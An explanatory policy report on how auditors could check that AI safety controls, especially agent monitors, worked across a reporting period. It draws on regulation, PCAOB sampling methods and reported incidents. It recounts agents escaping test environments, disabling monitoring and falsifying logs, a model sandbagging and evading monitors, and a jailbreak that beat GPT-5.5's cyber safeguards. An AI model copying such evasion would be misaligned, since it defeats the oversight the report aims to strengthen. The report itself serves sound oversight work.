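1. Use internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
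2. Empower an internal team to make sure the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and to have problems fixed.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether they are operating as intended.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board to receive reports from these teams and auditors and make sure that problems are fixed.

The second and third layers come closer to requiring operating effectiveness than anything in the state laws, because someone has to check that the controls are running. A published plan wouldn't be enough. The layers also cover training, when OpenAI's agents caused some of their worst problems.

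But none of the four layers specifies a reporting period, a frequency or an audit standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor and no single testing method. A company could hire an evaluator to test its monitor for a week and claim to have met the third layer. The reports go to the board committee, and the layers don't require companies to publish them. The signatories said their commitments would give customers and the public confidence, but the public would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what the auditors found.

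On 3 December the companies and administration officials agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House as saying that the companies also agreed to announce a "roadmap and timeline" by then for technical controls that monitor their models.

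Signatories to the accord are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review their compliance.

So a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would apply. That could work well if the auditor points out vague standards, although an auditor that wrote the standards would be checking its own work. The board committee could meet only weeks after the auditor was hired, too early to see much evidence of how controls worked. The December dates are for setup, and none is a deadline for an audit report.

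Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as reporting that the meeting "adds heft" to the nonbinding agreement. Public deadlines make it easier to notice if a company doesn't hire an auditor. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

Companies probably can't use the accord to avoid the Illinois audit, because it is a voluntary pledge that doesn't require independent audits. Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if the federal standard requires independent audits at least about as strict as Illinois's own.

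### Enforcement and California's suit against OpenAI

In Illinois, the attorney general can sue a large developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may worry developers more than the fine. The state's emergency management agency can also fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly disclosure statement, which lists its owners and contacts, or for failing to correct false information in it. California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. The EU can fine a company that breaks the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever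 is higher.

Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework. This could matter for voluntary period reports. If a company claimed that its monitor had run all year, the law would protect it only if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that hadn't noticed the August outage might have made the claim in good faith, but the claim might still be unreasonable if the company had never checked whether the monitor was running.

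California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which suggests that the suit doesn't rest mainly on SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI's monitoring records from those weeks would be important evidence.

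Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office claims OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

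OpenAI replies that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters the company had published a technical report and an independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He argued that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

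OpenAI published a lot about the Hugging Face attack, but that doesn't answer the state's questions about the other 79 or more incidents. None of the state laws clearly requires OpenAI to publish a dated list of those incidents.

The suit may also make companies more cautious about disclosure. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October announcement that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A period report should include failures like this. Regulators have good reason to use the disclosure, but other developers will notice that the state is using it against the company that made it.

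## How can anyone tell that a control worked for the whole period?

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to assess frontier developers' internal controls, but the law doesn't explain how to test them. Financial auditors already have methods for testing a control that operates thousands of times a year. These methods work well for some questions about AI, such as whether a monitor was running in August, but much less well for determining whether the monitor would have caught an agent that was trying to hide.

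### Four ways to test a control

The PCAOB lists four tests of whether a control operated and ranks them by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance.

An auditor could use inquiry or observation to check the agent monitor that was off for 15 days in August. For inquiry, the auditor asks the engineer in charge whether the monitor ran all year. The PCAOB doesn't accept inquiry alone as enough evidence that a control is effective, and here the engineer might honestly but mistakenly say yes. For observation, the auditor spends an afternoon watching a staff member handle the monitor's alerts. This is good evidence about that afternoon, though people may be more careful when an auditor is watching.

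Inspection means reading records, such as the monitor's logs, the alerts it raised and the approvals for changes to its settings. Unlike observation, it lets the auditor check what happened in August. In reperformance, the auditor independently carries out the control again. For example, the auditor could run the same version of the monitor over stored transcripts of agents' work and compare the results with the original alerts.

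Rerunning a control is the strongest test on PCAOB's list, but it doesn't by itself show that the control worked for the whole period. If the auditor reruns the monitor in December on transcripts from August, the results show how well it judges those transcripts. The auditor also has to inspect the logs to check that the monitor was running in August.

The PCAOB asks for more evidence when a control is more likely to fail or when its failure would matter more. It generally treats automated controls as lower risk than manual ones, but only if the company also has good controls over its software and systems. Those controls matter because an ordinary software update can cut a monitor off, as happened in the example. The PCAOB also notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than that it is. One day of missing reviews is enough to disprove the claim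 that the monitor checked every action, but proving it takes more than a single day of complete reviews.

### Which list does the auditor sample from?

To test a sample, an auditor needs a list of every instance in which the control should have operated, because any instance missing from the list can't be selected. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling that dates from 1983, notes that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor looking for bills that a company forgot to record should start from its later payments, because companies usually pay those bills eventually.

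To check the agent monitor's coverage, the auditor needs a list of runs that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as the logs of the servers that run the model. The monitor's own log is the most convenient list, but it contains only runs the monitor reviewed, so any sample from it would show 100% coverage. It would also omit the 1.5 million tasks from the August outage. Before choosing a sample, the auditor should compare the total number of runs in the two records for each day.

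Anthropic's contractor platforms are a real example, because the company lost its record of flags there along with the filters. An auditor who checked whether staff had reviewed every flagged request could have found no missed reviews for those eleven months. The Office of Rep. Casar raised the same problem when it asked what Anthropic's review of its test runs had covered.

AI agents can also interfere with the records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face and estimated that about 10% of agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the investigators found signs that agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own actions. An auditor should therefore prefer records that the agents can't write to.

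If a record is missing and no other test is possible, the PCAOB tells auditors to ordinarily count that instance as a failure. Without this rule, a developer could improve its results by discarding logs that show failures, though the rule may be harsh on a developer that lost its logs by accident.

### How many instances are enough?

Suppose the auditor has a complete list and chooses instances from it at random. Let p be the highest failure rate that the auditor would tolerate. If the control really fails at rate p, the chance that one randomly chosen instance is fine is 1 − p. The chance that n of them are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so that a control this bad would rarely produce a clean sample:

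(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The last column of the table applies the result to an agent that carries out 100,000 tasks a day, or 36.5 million a year.

| Tolerable failure rate | Instances to test, if none fails | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,825,000 |
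| 1% | 299 | 365,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3,650 |

When the tolerable rate p is small, the required sample size n is close to 3 divided by p, so a rate ten times lower needs a sample about ten times larger. The total number of tasks has almost no effect on the required sample size unless that total is very small.

In a similar example from the PCAOB, the tolerable exception rate is 5%. If the auditor finds no exceptions in a sample of 60, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. Two or more exceptions may make that risk too high. For 95% confidence, an auditor needs to test 59 instances if the plan allows no exceptions and 93 if it allows one.

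The 95% means that if the control had failed 5% of the time or more, at least 95% of samples this size would have included an exception. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the control worked.

The August outage affected about 4.1% of the year's tasks. An auditor who drew 59 tasks at random from a complete list for the year would have a 92% chance of picking at least one that the monitor missed, but no chance if the tasks were drawn from the monitor's own log. The PCAOB says the selection method should ideally be able to pick items from the entire period. A sample of 59 tasks from December could not show whether the monitor worked in August.

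Even a good sample would probably miss a shorter outage. If the monitor had been off for one day, a sample of 59 tasks would have had only a 15% chance of including one from that day. A daily automated comparison of the two totals would find either outage. Gomez and colleagues call such automated checks continuous auditing, and warn that it needs a lot of initial investment, specialist skills and strong data security. I'd still use it for anything a computer can count, and keep samples for questions that need judgement, such as whether staff dealt with each alert properly.

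### How many failures are tolerable?

The PCAOB suggests a tolerable failure rate of 5% or less when an auditor plans to rely heavily on a control and the sample used to test it, and perhaps 10% or more when the auditor will rely less on the control or has other evidence. It also accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. This is often reasonable in bookkeeping, because a payment that nobody approved may still have been proper.

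A 5% failure rate might also be fine for an AI control such as a rule that staff label test results within a day, but it would be alarming for a filter meant to block help with biological weapons. Auditors can't calculate the tolerable rate from a formula, so the criteria should state it for each control before testing begins.

The cause of an exception also matters. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether a failure was an honest error or deliberate. A monitor that missed ten runs because someone mistyped a setting may be simple to fix, but if it missed one run because an agent switched it off, the auditor should doubt its other results as well.

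### Rare failures and attackers

Random samples contain very few harmful attempts. If one run in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 299 has about a 0.3% chance of including any. The auditor would learn that the monitor processed 299 harmless runs, and almost nothing about whether it can catch a harmful one.

Staff would need a very large sample to estimate how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 missed when it searched Anthropic's contractor exchanges. If they read 29,956 randomly chosen exchanges that Sonnet 5 hadn't flagged and found nothing harmful, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.01% were harmful. But 0.01% of 133 million is still 13,300 exchanges. Staff could test Sonnet 5 more efficiently by hiding known dangerous conversations among the others and counting how many it found.

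Random tests can also understate the risk from attackers, who don't choose their requests at random. If a filter blocks 9,999 of every 10,000 ways of phrasing a dangerous request, a random test would probably give it a score close to 100%. But an attacker who found a phrasing that worked could keep using it, and the filter would fail every time.

*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how experts at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model. They found a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and then built software to reuse it.

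OpenAI concludes that a safeguard test should match the attacker it represents. The report should also state which version of the safeguards the testers faced and how much time, money or computing power they had. For example, it might say that four experts spent 200 hours in May trying to get past the filter and failed. This would be more useful to readers than a failure rate from ordinary traffic, though it isn't a failure rate itself. OpenAI also warns that giving testers too many resources can overstate the danger, which is fair if the real attackers are likely to be amateurs.

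### What should a developer measure?

A developer needs several measures because no single test is enough. Coverage is the share of activity that the control reviewed. Time in service is the share of the period in which the control was working. The two can differ if, for example, a monitor runs all day but one group of agents sends it nothing. A developer that reviews only a sample of activity should also report the size of the sample.

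The detection rate is the share of planted harmful cases that the control catches. In the earlier example, the control caught 95% of 200 planted cases. Allowing for chance, the true rate for similar cases is probably between about 91% and 97%. If a developer planted only 20 cases a month, its measured rate would fluctuate from month to month even if the monitor never changed.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that the control flags. Developers should report it with the detection rate, because a monitor that flags everything will catch every planted case. Even a low rate can produce more alerts than staff can read. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 daily tasks are harmful, and the monitor flags all 10 along with 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 1,010 alerts a day, and only about one in a hundred would be real. If they had time to read only 200, picked at random,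 they'd catch about two of the ten harmful tasks.

Under a PCAOB rule, if two controls have to work together to reduce a risk, the auditor should treat them as one and count a failure in either. So a harmful task that the monitor flags but nobody reads should count as a miss. According to rud.is, automated filtering at Anthropic leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to review by hand. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic hasn't extensively evaluated the summarising and human review stages of its process. A detection rate for the monitor alone can't establish whether the company is filtering out the right cases.

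Developers should also report separately how long they took to notice each failure and how long they then took to repair it. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. But the access had been open for several weeks. If Anthropic had published only the 90-minute figure, readers would have got a much better impression of its controls than the full account supports.

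The last measure is the number of approved exemptions. A developer may have good reasons to switch a control off for some users, such as researchers who need to study dangerous requests. For each exemption, the developer should record who approved it, why, what it covers and when it ends. The setting that disabled Anthropic's filters for contractors was meant only for internal use, and a regular review of who was using it might have caught the mistake months earlier.

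### What have developers published?

Some developers have published figures of this kind. The table's figures are mostly about monitors for AI agents, and nearly all of them come from the developers themselves.

| Control | Published figure | How the figure was obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of internal traffic | Less than 0.1% not covered | OpenAI's own figure for its traffic | Charnock and colleagues |
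| Anthropic's monitoring of internal traffic | From 100% of some kinds to 0.02% of the least-sampled kind | Sampling rates in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | rud.is |
| Anthropic's monitors | More than 80% of cases caught | Anthropic's own figure | Charnock and colleagues |
| Anthropic's monitor for models in training | About 90% of known cheating methods reliably detected | Anthropic tested the monitor on known examples | Charnock and colleagues |
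| Agent monitors that METR studied | 52% of cases caught without access to the agent's reasoning, 80% with it | METR compared average catch rates | Charnock and colleagues |
| OpenAI's monitor for a long-running model | "Considerably more" misbehaviour caught; no rate | OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on contractor platforms | 0% of about 133 million exchanges covered, May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic discovered the gap later | The Next Web |

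Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake, because leaving out even a tiny share of traffic can be very dangerous if that traffic is high-risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI, whose figure looks excellent, wasn't running its monitors of models' reasoning on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The effect of Anthropic's sampling rates varies just as widely. The company monitored 25% of one group of consequential actions by coding agents, but only 0.2% of another broad category. If an agent takes 100 harmful actions in that second category and the monitor samples each action independently, the chance that it checks at least one is about 18%. With 1,000 harmful actions, the chance rises to about 86%. Light sampling can therefore reveal a long campaign, but it is poorly suited to catching an agent that does its damage in relatively few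 actions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. That is probably a big improvement, but readers can't measure it without knowing when the change happened and what share of use was monitored before and after.

The detection rates depend heavily on how hard the test is. Anthropic's monitor for models in training reliably detected about 90% of known cheating methods, which are ways for a model to score well without doing the task properly. In a harder test, a model could repeatedly rewrite its cheating after seeing the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the tested methods then fell below the severity level the monitor was meant to flag. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, and a real agent might never see the monitor's reasoning. Still, readers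 who knew only the 90% figure would probably be too confident that the monitor would catch a model trying to avoid detection.

OpenAI's replays had a different problem. The company judged every action that its new monitor missed to be of low severity. But it noted that a model won't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay. If OpenAI replayed 20 incidents and the model misbehaved again in only 12, the detection rate should be a share of the 12. (These numbers are invented.)

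The figure for Anthropic's misuse filters measures only how much contractor traffic the filters did not screen. It does not measure how many dangerous requests they catch, or how many harmless ones they block, when they are on.

### Three months of one monitor

An invented example shows how a developer could combine coverage and detection over a period of three equal months. Each month, the developer measures the share of agent runs that the monitor covered and plants a new set of harmful cases among those runs. The monitor works well for two months. In the third, the developer gives its agents new tools, and the monitor can't read some of their records.

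Multiplying coverage by detection gives an estimate of the share of harmful attempts that the monitor caught in a month. The estimate is about 94% (0.99 × 0.95) for the first month and 56% (0.80 × 0.70) for the third.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs covered | 99% | 99% | 80% | 93% |
| Planted cases detected | 95% | 95% | 70% | 87% |
| Estimated harmful attempts caught | 94% | 94% | 56% | 81% |

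If harmful attempts are spread evenly over the three months, the monitor catches 81% of them, but a developer that tested only in the first month would report 94%. With 100 harmful attempts a month, readers of that report would expect about 18 misses over the whole period. There would actually be about 56, including 44 in the third month.

A test in the third month alone would also be misleading, because readers might think the monitor had caught only 56% all along. The 81% average is little help to someone who used the agent only that month. The developer should publish all three monthly figures as well as the average, so that customers can see when the monitor got worse.

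### When would 81% be wrong?

Harmful attempts may not be spread evenly across the months. If attackers noticed that the monitor had got worse and half of all attempts came in the third month, the monitor would catch only 75% of them. A developer could weight each month by its number of agent runs instead, but the busiest months for attackers may not be the busiest months for ordinary users.

The calculation also treats the runs the monitor didn't cover as no riskier than the others. Suppose the uncovered 20% of runs in the third month contained half of that month's harmful attempts. The monitor would then catch 35% of that month's attempts instead of 56%, and the figure for the whole period would fall to 74%. This is a realistic worry because, according to rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of alignment risk occurred in the category it sampled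 at 0.2%.

The error could also go the other way. Charnock and colleagues say that developers often use their stronger monitors on riskier activity because using them on everything would cost too much. If a developer sorted its agents' activity by risk accurately, the runs the stronger monitors didn't cover might be nearly harmless. The developer could show this by reporting coverage and detection separately for each level of risk. An auditor would then check how the developer assigned runs to each level, since an agent that could make its work look low-risk might escape the stronger monitors.

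The planted cases might be easier to catch than real ones. Developers can make them more realistic by basing them on past incidents, as OpenAI did, but this covers only incidents that somebody noticed. Models may also recognise a test. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. An agent that suspected a planted case might behave better than usual, leaving the monitor with nothing to catch. The developer can avoid this by giving the monitor a fixed transcript of past misbehaviour, but then the developer learns less about what a live agent would try.

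The number of unnoticed failures is the hardest to check, because the developer could see the same number of alerts whether the monitor missed few attempts or many. If the monitor caught 244 harmful attempts and its true catch rate was 81%, there were about 300 attempts and it missed about 56. If the true rate was 50%, there were 488 attempts and it missed 244.

A second source of reports can help estimate how many harmful runs went unnoticed. Suppose the monitor finds 80 harmful runs in a month, employees independently report 50, and 40 are on both lists. The monitor found 40 of the employees' 50, or 80%, so its 80 runs are probably about 80% of the total, which would be about 100. Together, the monitor and the employees found 90, so about 10 went unnoticed.

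Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI has compared its monitors with reports from employees, so OpenAI may already have the data for a comparison like this. The estimate works only if the two sources find runs independently. An agent that hides well enough to fool the monitor will probably fool the employees too, so the true number of unnoticed runs is likely higher than 10.

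## What happens to a report when the model changes?

A period report covers several months as a unit, but a frontier developer may run several models in that time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, and at that rate a 12-month report would cover about three releases. Anthropic alone released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 between June and September 2026. If the model changes between February and May, an auditor who tested a monitor in February may know little about how well it worked in May, even if the monitor stayed the same.

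### What can change?

Developers can change four things during a reporting period, and each can make an earlier test result misleading.

| What changes | Example | Why an earlier result may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The developer trains the model further or replaces it | The new version may misbehave more often, or in ways the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Tools and instructions around the model | Agents get a web browser, or the developer rewrites their standing instructions | The same model can do more damage, and may leave records the monitor can't read |
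| The safeguard | An engineer raises the threshold at which a filter blocks a request | The filter that the auditor tested is no longer running |
| Who has access | Contractors or new customers start using the model | The safeguard may not cover them, or they may try things that earlier users didn't |

Customers may not notice these changes, because a product's name can stay the same. EU rules can also treat the different versions as one model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies writing their own frameworks, quotes the relevant European Commission guidelines. Under these guidelines, everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the first stage of training) belongs to the same model's life cycle, so a developer could retrain a model repeatedly and still have one model. An auditor needs to tie test results to a smaller unit,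 such as a version with particular weights, tools, instructions and safeguards.

Attackers also change, and developers' change logs won't record that. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI.

### Why was GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor?

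Many monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts. An agent about to delete records may write out its plan first, and the monitor can then flag it. How much a monitor catches therefore depends partly on how much the model writes down, which is why the monitors in METR's comparison did much better when they could read agents' reasoning.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and could sometimes get past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The model card calls the decrease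 in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

A monitor that worked well on Sol could catch less on Astra, even with the same code, threshold and staff.

This evidence is limited because it comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. It shows more about what Astra can do than about how often it hides anything in ordinary use. OpenAI writes in the system card that it has seen no evidence of Astra concealing its reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

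Fewer harmful attempts can make up for weaker monitoring. If a model makes 100 harmful attempts and the monitor catches 95% of them, five get through. The same number get through if its successor makes 50 attempts and the monitor catches 90%.

A fall in flags can mean either less misbehaviour or less detection. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of an old model's 100 harmful actions, then flags 45 harmful actions by a new model. The new model might have taken 50 harmful actions, of which the monitor caught 90%, or 75, of which it caught 60%. To interpret OpenAI's result, readers would need to know whether the process that raised the flags relied on Astra's chain of thought.

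OpenAI also changed the safeguard at the same launch, extending its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customer use of Astra that involves tools. A report that gave only coverage would show a clear improvement, while one that gave only detection might show a decline. Suppose coverage rises from 60% to 100% while detection falls from 80% to 60%. The monitor now catches 60% of all harmful attempts instead of 48%, even though it misses 40% of those it reviews, up from 20%.

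Later models' reasoning may be harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that sends information through the same parts of a network repeatedly. This can let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer follow models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without one, each developer can decide for itself how much monitorability to give up.

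### What if the new model misbehaves more often?

The monitor in the three-month example caught about 94% of harmful attempts in each of the first two months and 56% in the third. It caught 81% overall, assuming the same number of attempts each month. Suppose the developer also switched to a new model at the start of the third month, and the new model makes harmful attempts four times as often.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Whole period |
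|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 100 | 100 | 400 | 600 |
| Share caught | 94% | 94% | 56% | 69% |
| Attempts missed | 6 | 6 | 176 | 188 |

The share for the whole period is now an average weighted by the number of attempts:

(100 × 0.94 + 100 × 0.94 + 400 × 0.56) / 600 ≈ 0.69

The monitor caught the same percentage in each month as before, but the share caught over the whole period fell from 81% to 69%, and misses rose from about 56 to 188. A developer that published only the monthly percentages would report the same three figures in both cases.

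If the new model instead behaved better and made only 25 harmful attempts in the third month, the share caught over the period would rise to about 90%, even though the monitor had become worse at catching them.

The developer sees only the attempts that somebody catches, so it has to estimate the total. In the third month the monitor caught 224. Dividing by the current catch rate of 56% gives the correct total of 400, which means the monitor missed 176. If the developer hadn't retested the monitor and still used the old rate of 94%, it would estimate about 238 attempts and only 14 misses. An out-of-date test can therefore make the monitor look effective after its catch rate has fallen.

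### Fifty-nine tests and three models

A clean random sample of 59 limits a control's failure rate to less than 5%, with 95% confidence. That is still true of the average over the period if three models ran during it. But a customer who uses only the newest model cares about that model, and only about 20 of the 59 tests involved it if the three ran for equal times. The highest failure rate p that is consistent with 20 clean tests is:

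p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So the auditor can say only that the control probably failed less than 14% of the time with the newest model. The evidence about each version weakens quickly as the number of versions grows.

| Versions in the period | Clean tests of each, from about 59 | Limit on each version's failure rate | Total tests needed for a 5% limit on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 5% | 59 |
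| 3 | 20 | 14% | 177 |
| 6 | 10 | 26% | 354 |
| 12 | 5 | 45% | 708 |

The last column is slightly optimistic because it gives 95% confidence in each version separately. To have 95% confidence in all three conclusions at once, an auditor with three versions needs about 80 clean tests of each, or 240 in total.

Tests with planted cases have the same problem. If the developer in the earlier example split its 200 planted cases evenly among three models, the likely range for the detection rate would widen from 91–97% to about 87–98% for each model.

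A version that ran only briefly might not appear in the sample, so the auditor should sample each version separately and take more from versions that could do more harm.

An auditor could reasonably combine logging results across models if all the models send their records through the same logging software, because whether the software recorded a run probably doesn't depend on which model was running. Combining detection rates would be harder to justify after a finding like OpenAI's about Astra. The report should state which results the auditor combined and why.

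### Listing versions and testing each one

A developer can start with a dated inventory of which version ran on which days. The EU's code of practice already requires part of this. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a model report must describe the versions in use and how their safeguards and risks differ. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

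A complete inventory of models can still omit an important failure. Anthropic could have listed every model its contractors used without mentioning that the biological-weapons filters were off. The inventory also needs to cover tools, safeguards and groups of users, and to draw on records of what actually ran, because a list based on what engineers meant to deploy would have shown the filters as on.

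The number of combinations can also grow quickly. If each of three models runs with each of two versions of a filter for each of two groups of users, there are 12 combinations. Testing 59 instances of each would take 708 tests. Automated tests could easily cover that many, but staff would have a lot to review by hand. A developer could test the riskiest combinations thoroughly and the others lightly, as long as it published the number of tests for each.

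An auditor also cannot test an old version once the developer has deleted it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators need continued access to superseded models so that they can repeat earlier tests. For a period report, a developer would have to keep old filters and monitors as well as old models, at least until the auditor finished. Keeping them costs money and gives thieves more models to steal, but without them the auditor has to rely on the tests the developer ran at the time.

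### What should trigger a new test?

A developer can't repeat every test after every change, so it needs rules for when to retest. The EU code and METR's example framework both contain such rules. METR based its framework mainly on the code and describes the framework as neither state of the art nor a recommendation.

| Kind of change | Trigger in the EU code | Trigger in METR's example |
|---|---|---|
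| Training | Further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do | Each doubling of effective compute; the end of each later training phase |
| Tools and computing power | New tools, or more computing power when the model runs, if the effect is material | Before the model gets new tools or other abilities |
| Use and access | A material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems | Before new teams get access; before the model runs significant internal operations |
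| Safeguards | Safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective | A material change in the model's configuration, or in the assumptions behind accepting its risk |
| Events and evidence | Serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one; signs that earlier tests were inaccurate | New capabilities on benchmarks |
| Time | Six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions | Six months, with the same exceptions |

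Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. METR's doubling rule is easy to audit because it uses a number. But the template leaves a blank for companies to justify their choice of triggers, and an increase smaller than a doubling may still be unsafe.

The triggers also lead to different amounts of work. In METR's example, most of the specific triggers, such as new tools or wider access, require quick and possibly automated tests. The developer does a full assessment when it puts a model on the market, when something material changes, or after six months. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires an updated model report for most of the triggers. The trigger for weakened safeguards is in its rules on when a company must reassess its whole framework.

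The strongest EU rule covers deliberate changes. If a change to a model requires an updated report, the developer must finish both the report and a full risk assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. In the three-month example, this could have exposed the monitor's fall in detection before customers used the new tools. But the rule covers only changes that reach the market, so a developer can change a model it uses only internally without meeting this deadline.

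For other changes, the developer must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the reason for the update. If the developer doesn't notice that its monitor has got worse, that period doesn't begin.

The word "material" is also a problem because it leaves room for judgement, as does "significantly" in Anthropic's rule on when a new model needs its own risk analysis. Small changes can escape such rules even when they add up to a large one. If ten updates each lower a monitor's detection rate by one percentage point, none may seem material, but together they take the rate from 95% to 85%. A developer can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it tested fully, instead of with the version just before it.

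The access evaluators need for retesting can depend on how much the model has changed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that for a minor update, it may be enough to send the model requests and read its answers. A large jump in capability might call for some access to the model's internal workings, and a still larger one for full access. This is a sensible way to save effort, but an update that adds little capability could still make a model much harder to monitor. For example, the model might score no better on any test of biology or hacking but reveal much less in its chain of thought.

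Developers also need to decide which tests to repeat. OpenAI reran attacks from earlier testing periods on Astra and ran new rounds of automated attacks. The old attacks show whether known weaknesses have returned, and the new ones may reveal weaknesses that only the new model has.

### Can a developer rely on tests of a similar model?

Sometimes a new version differs so little from an old one that repeating every test would waste time. The EU code lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions for the risk in question:

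1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

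The reference model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment itself. This makes it harder for a developer to rely on a long chain of models that each differ slightly from the last. Reference models that were on the market before the code came out in July 2025 are exempt, though few new frontier models would score as low as those.

A developer that meets the conditions for every risk can skip the six-month update and doesn't have to hire independent outside evaluators for the new model.

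Astra would fail the benchmark condition if OpenAI compared it with Sol, because OpenAI describes Astra as a significant step up in cyber capabilities. But a less capable model that was just as hard to monitor could pass, because its benchmark scores would be low enough. It would fail the third condition only if the developer had noticed the difference in monitorability and thought it could materially increase the risk. A developer that hadn't measured monitorability could honestly say it knew of no such difference.

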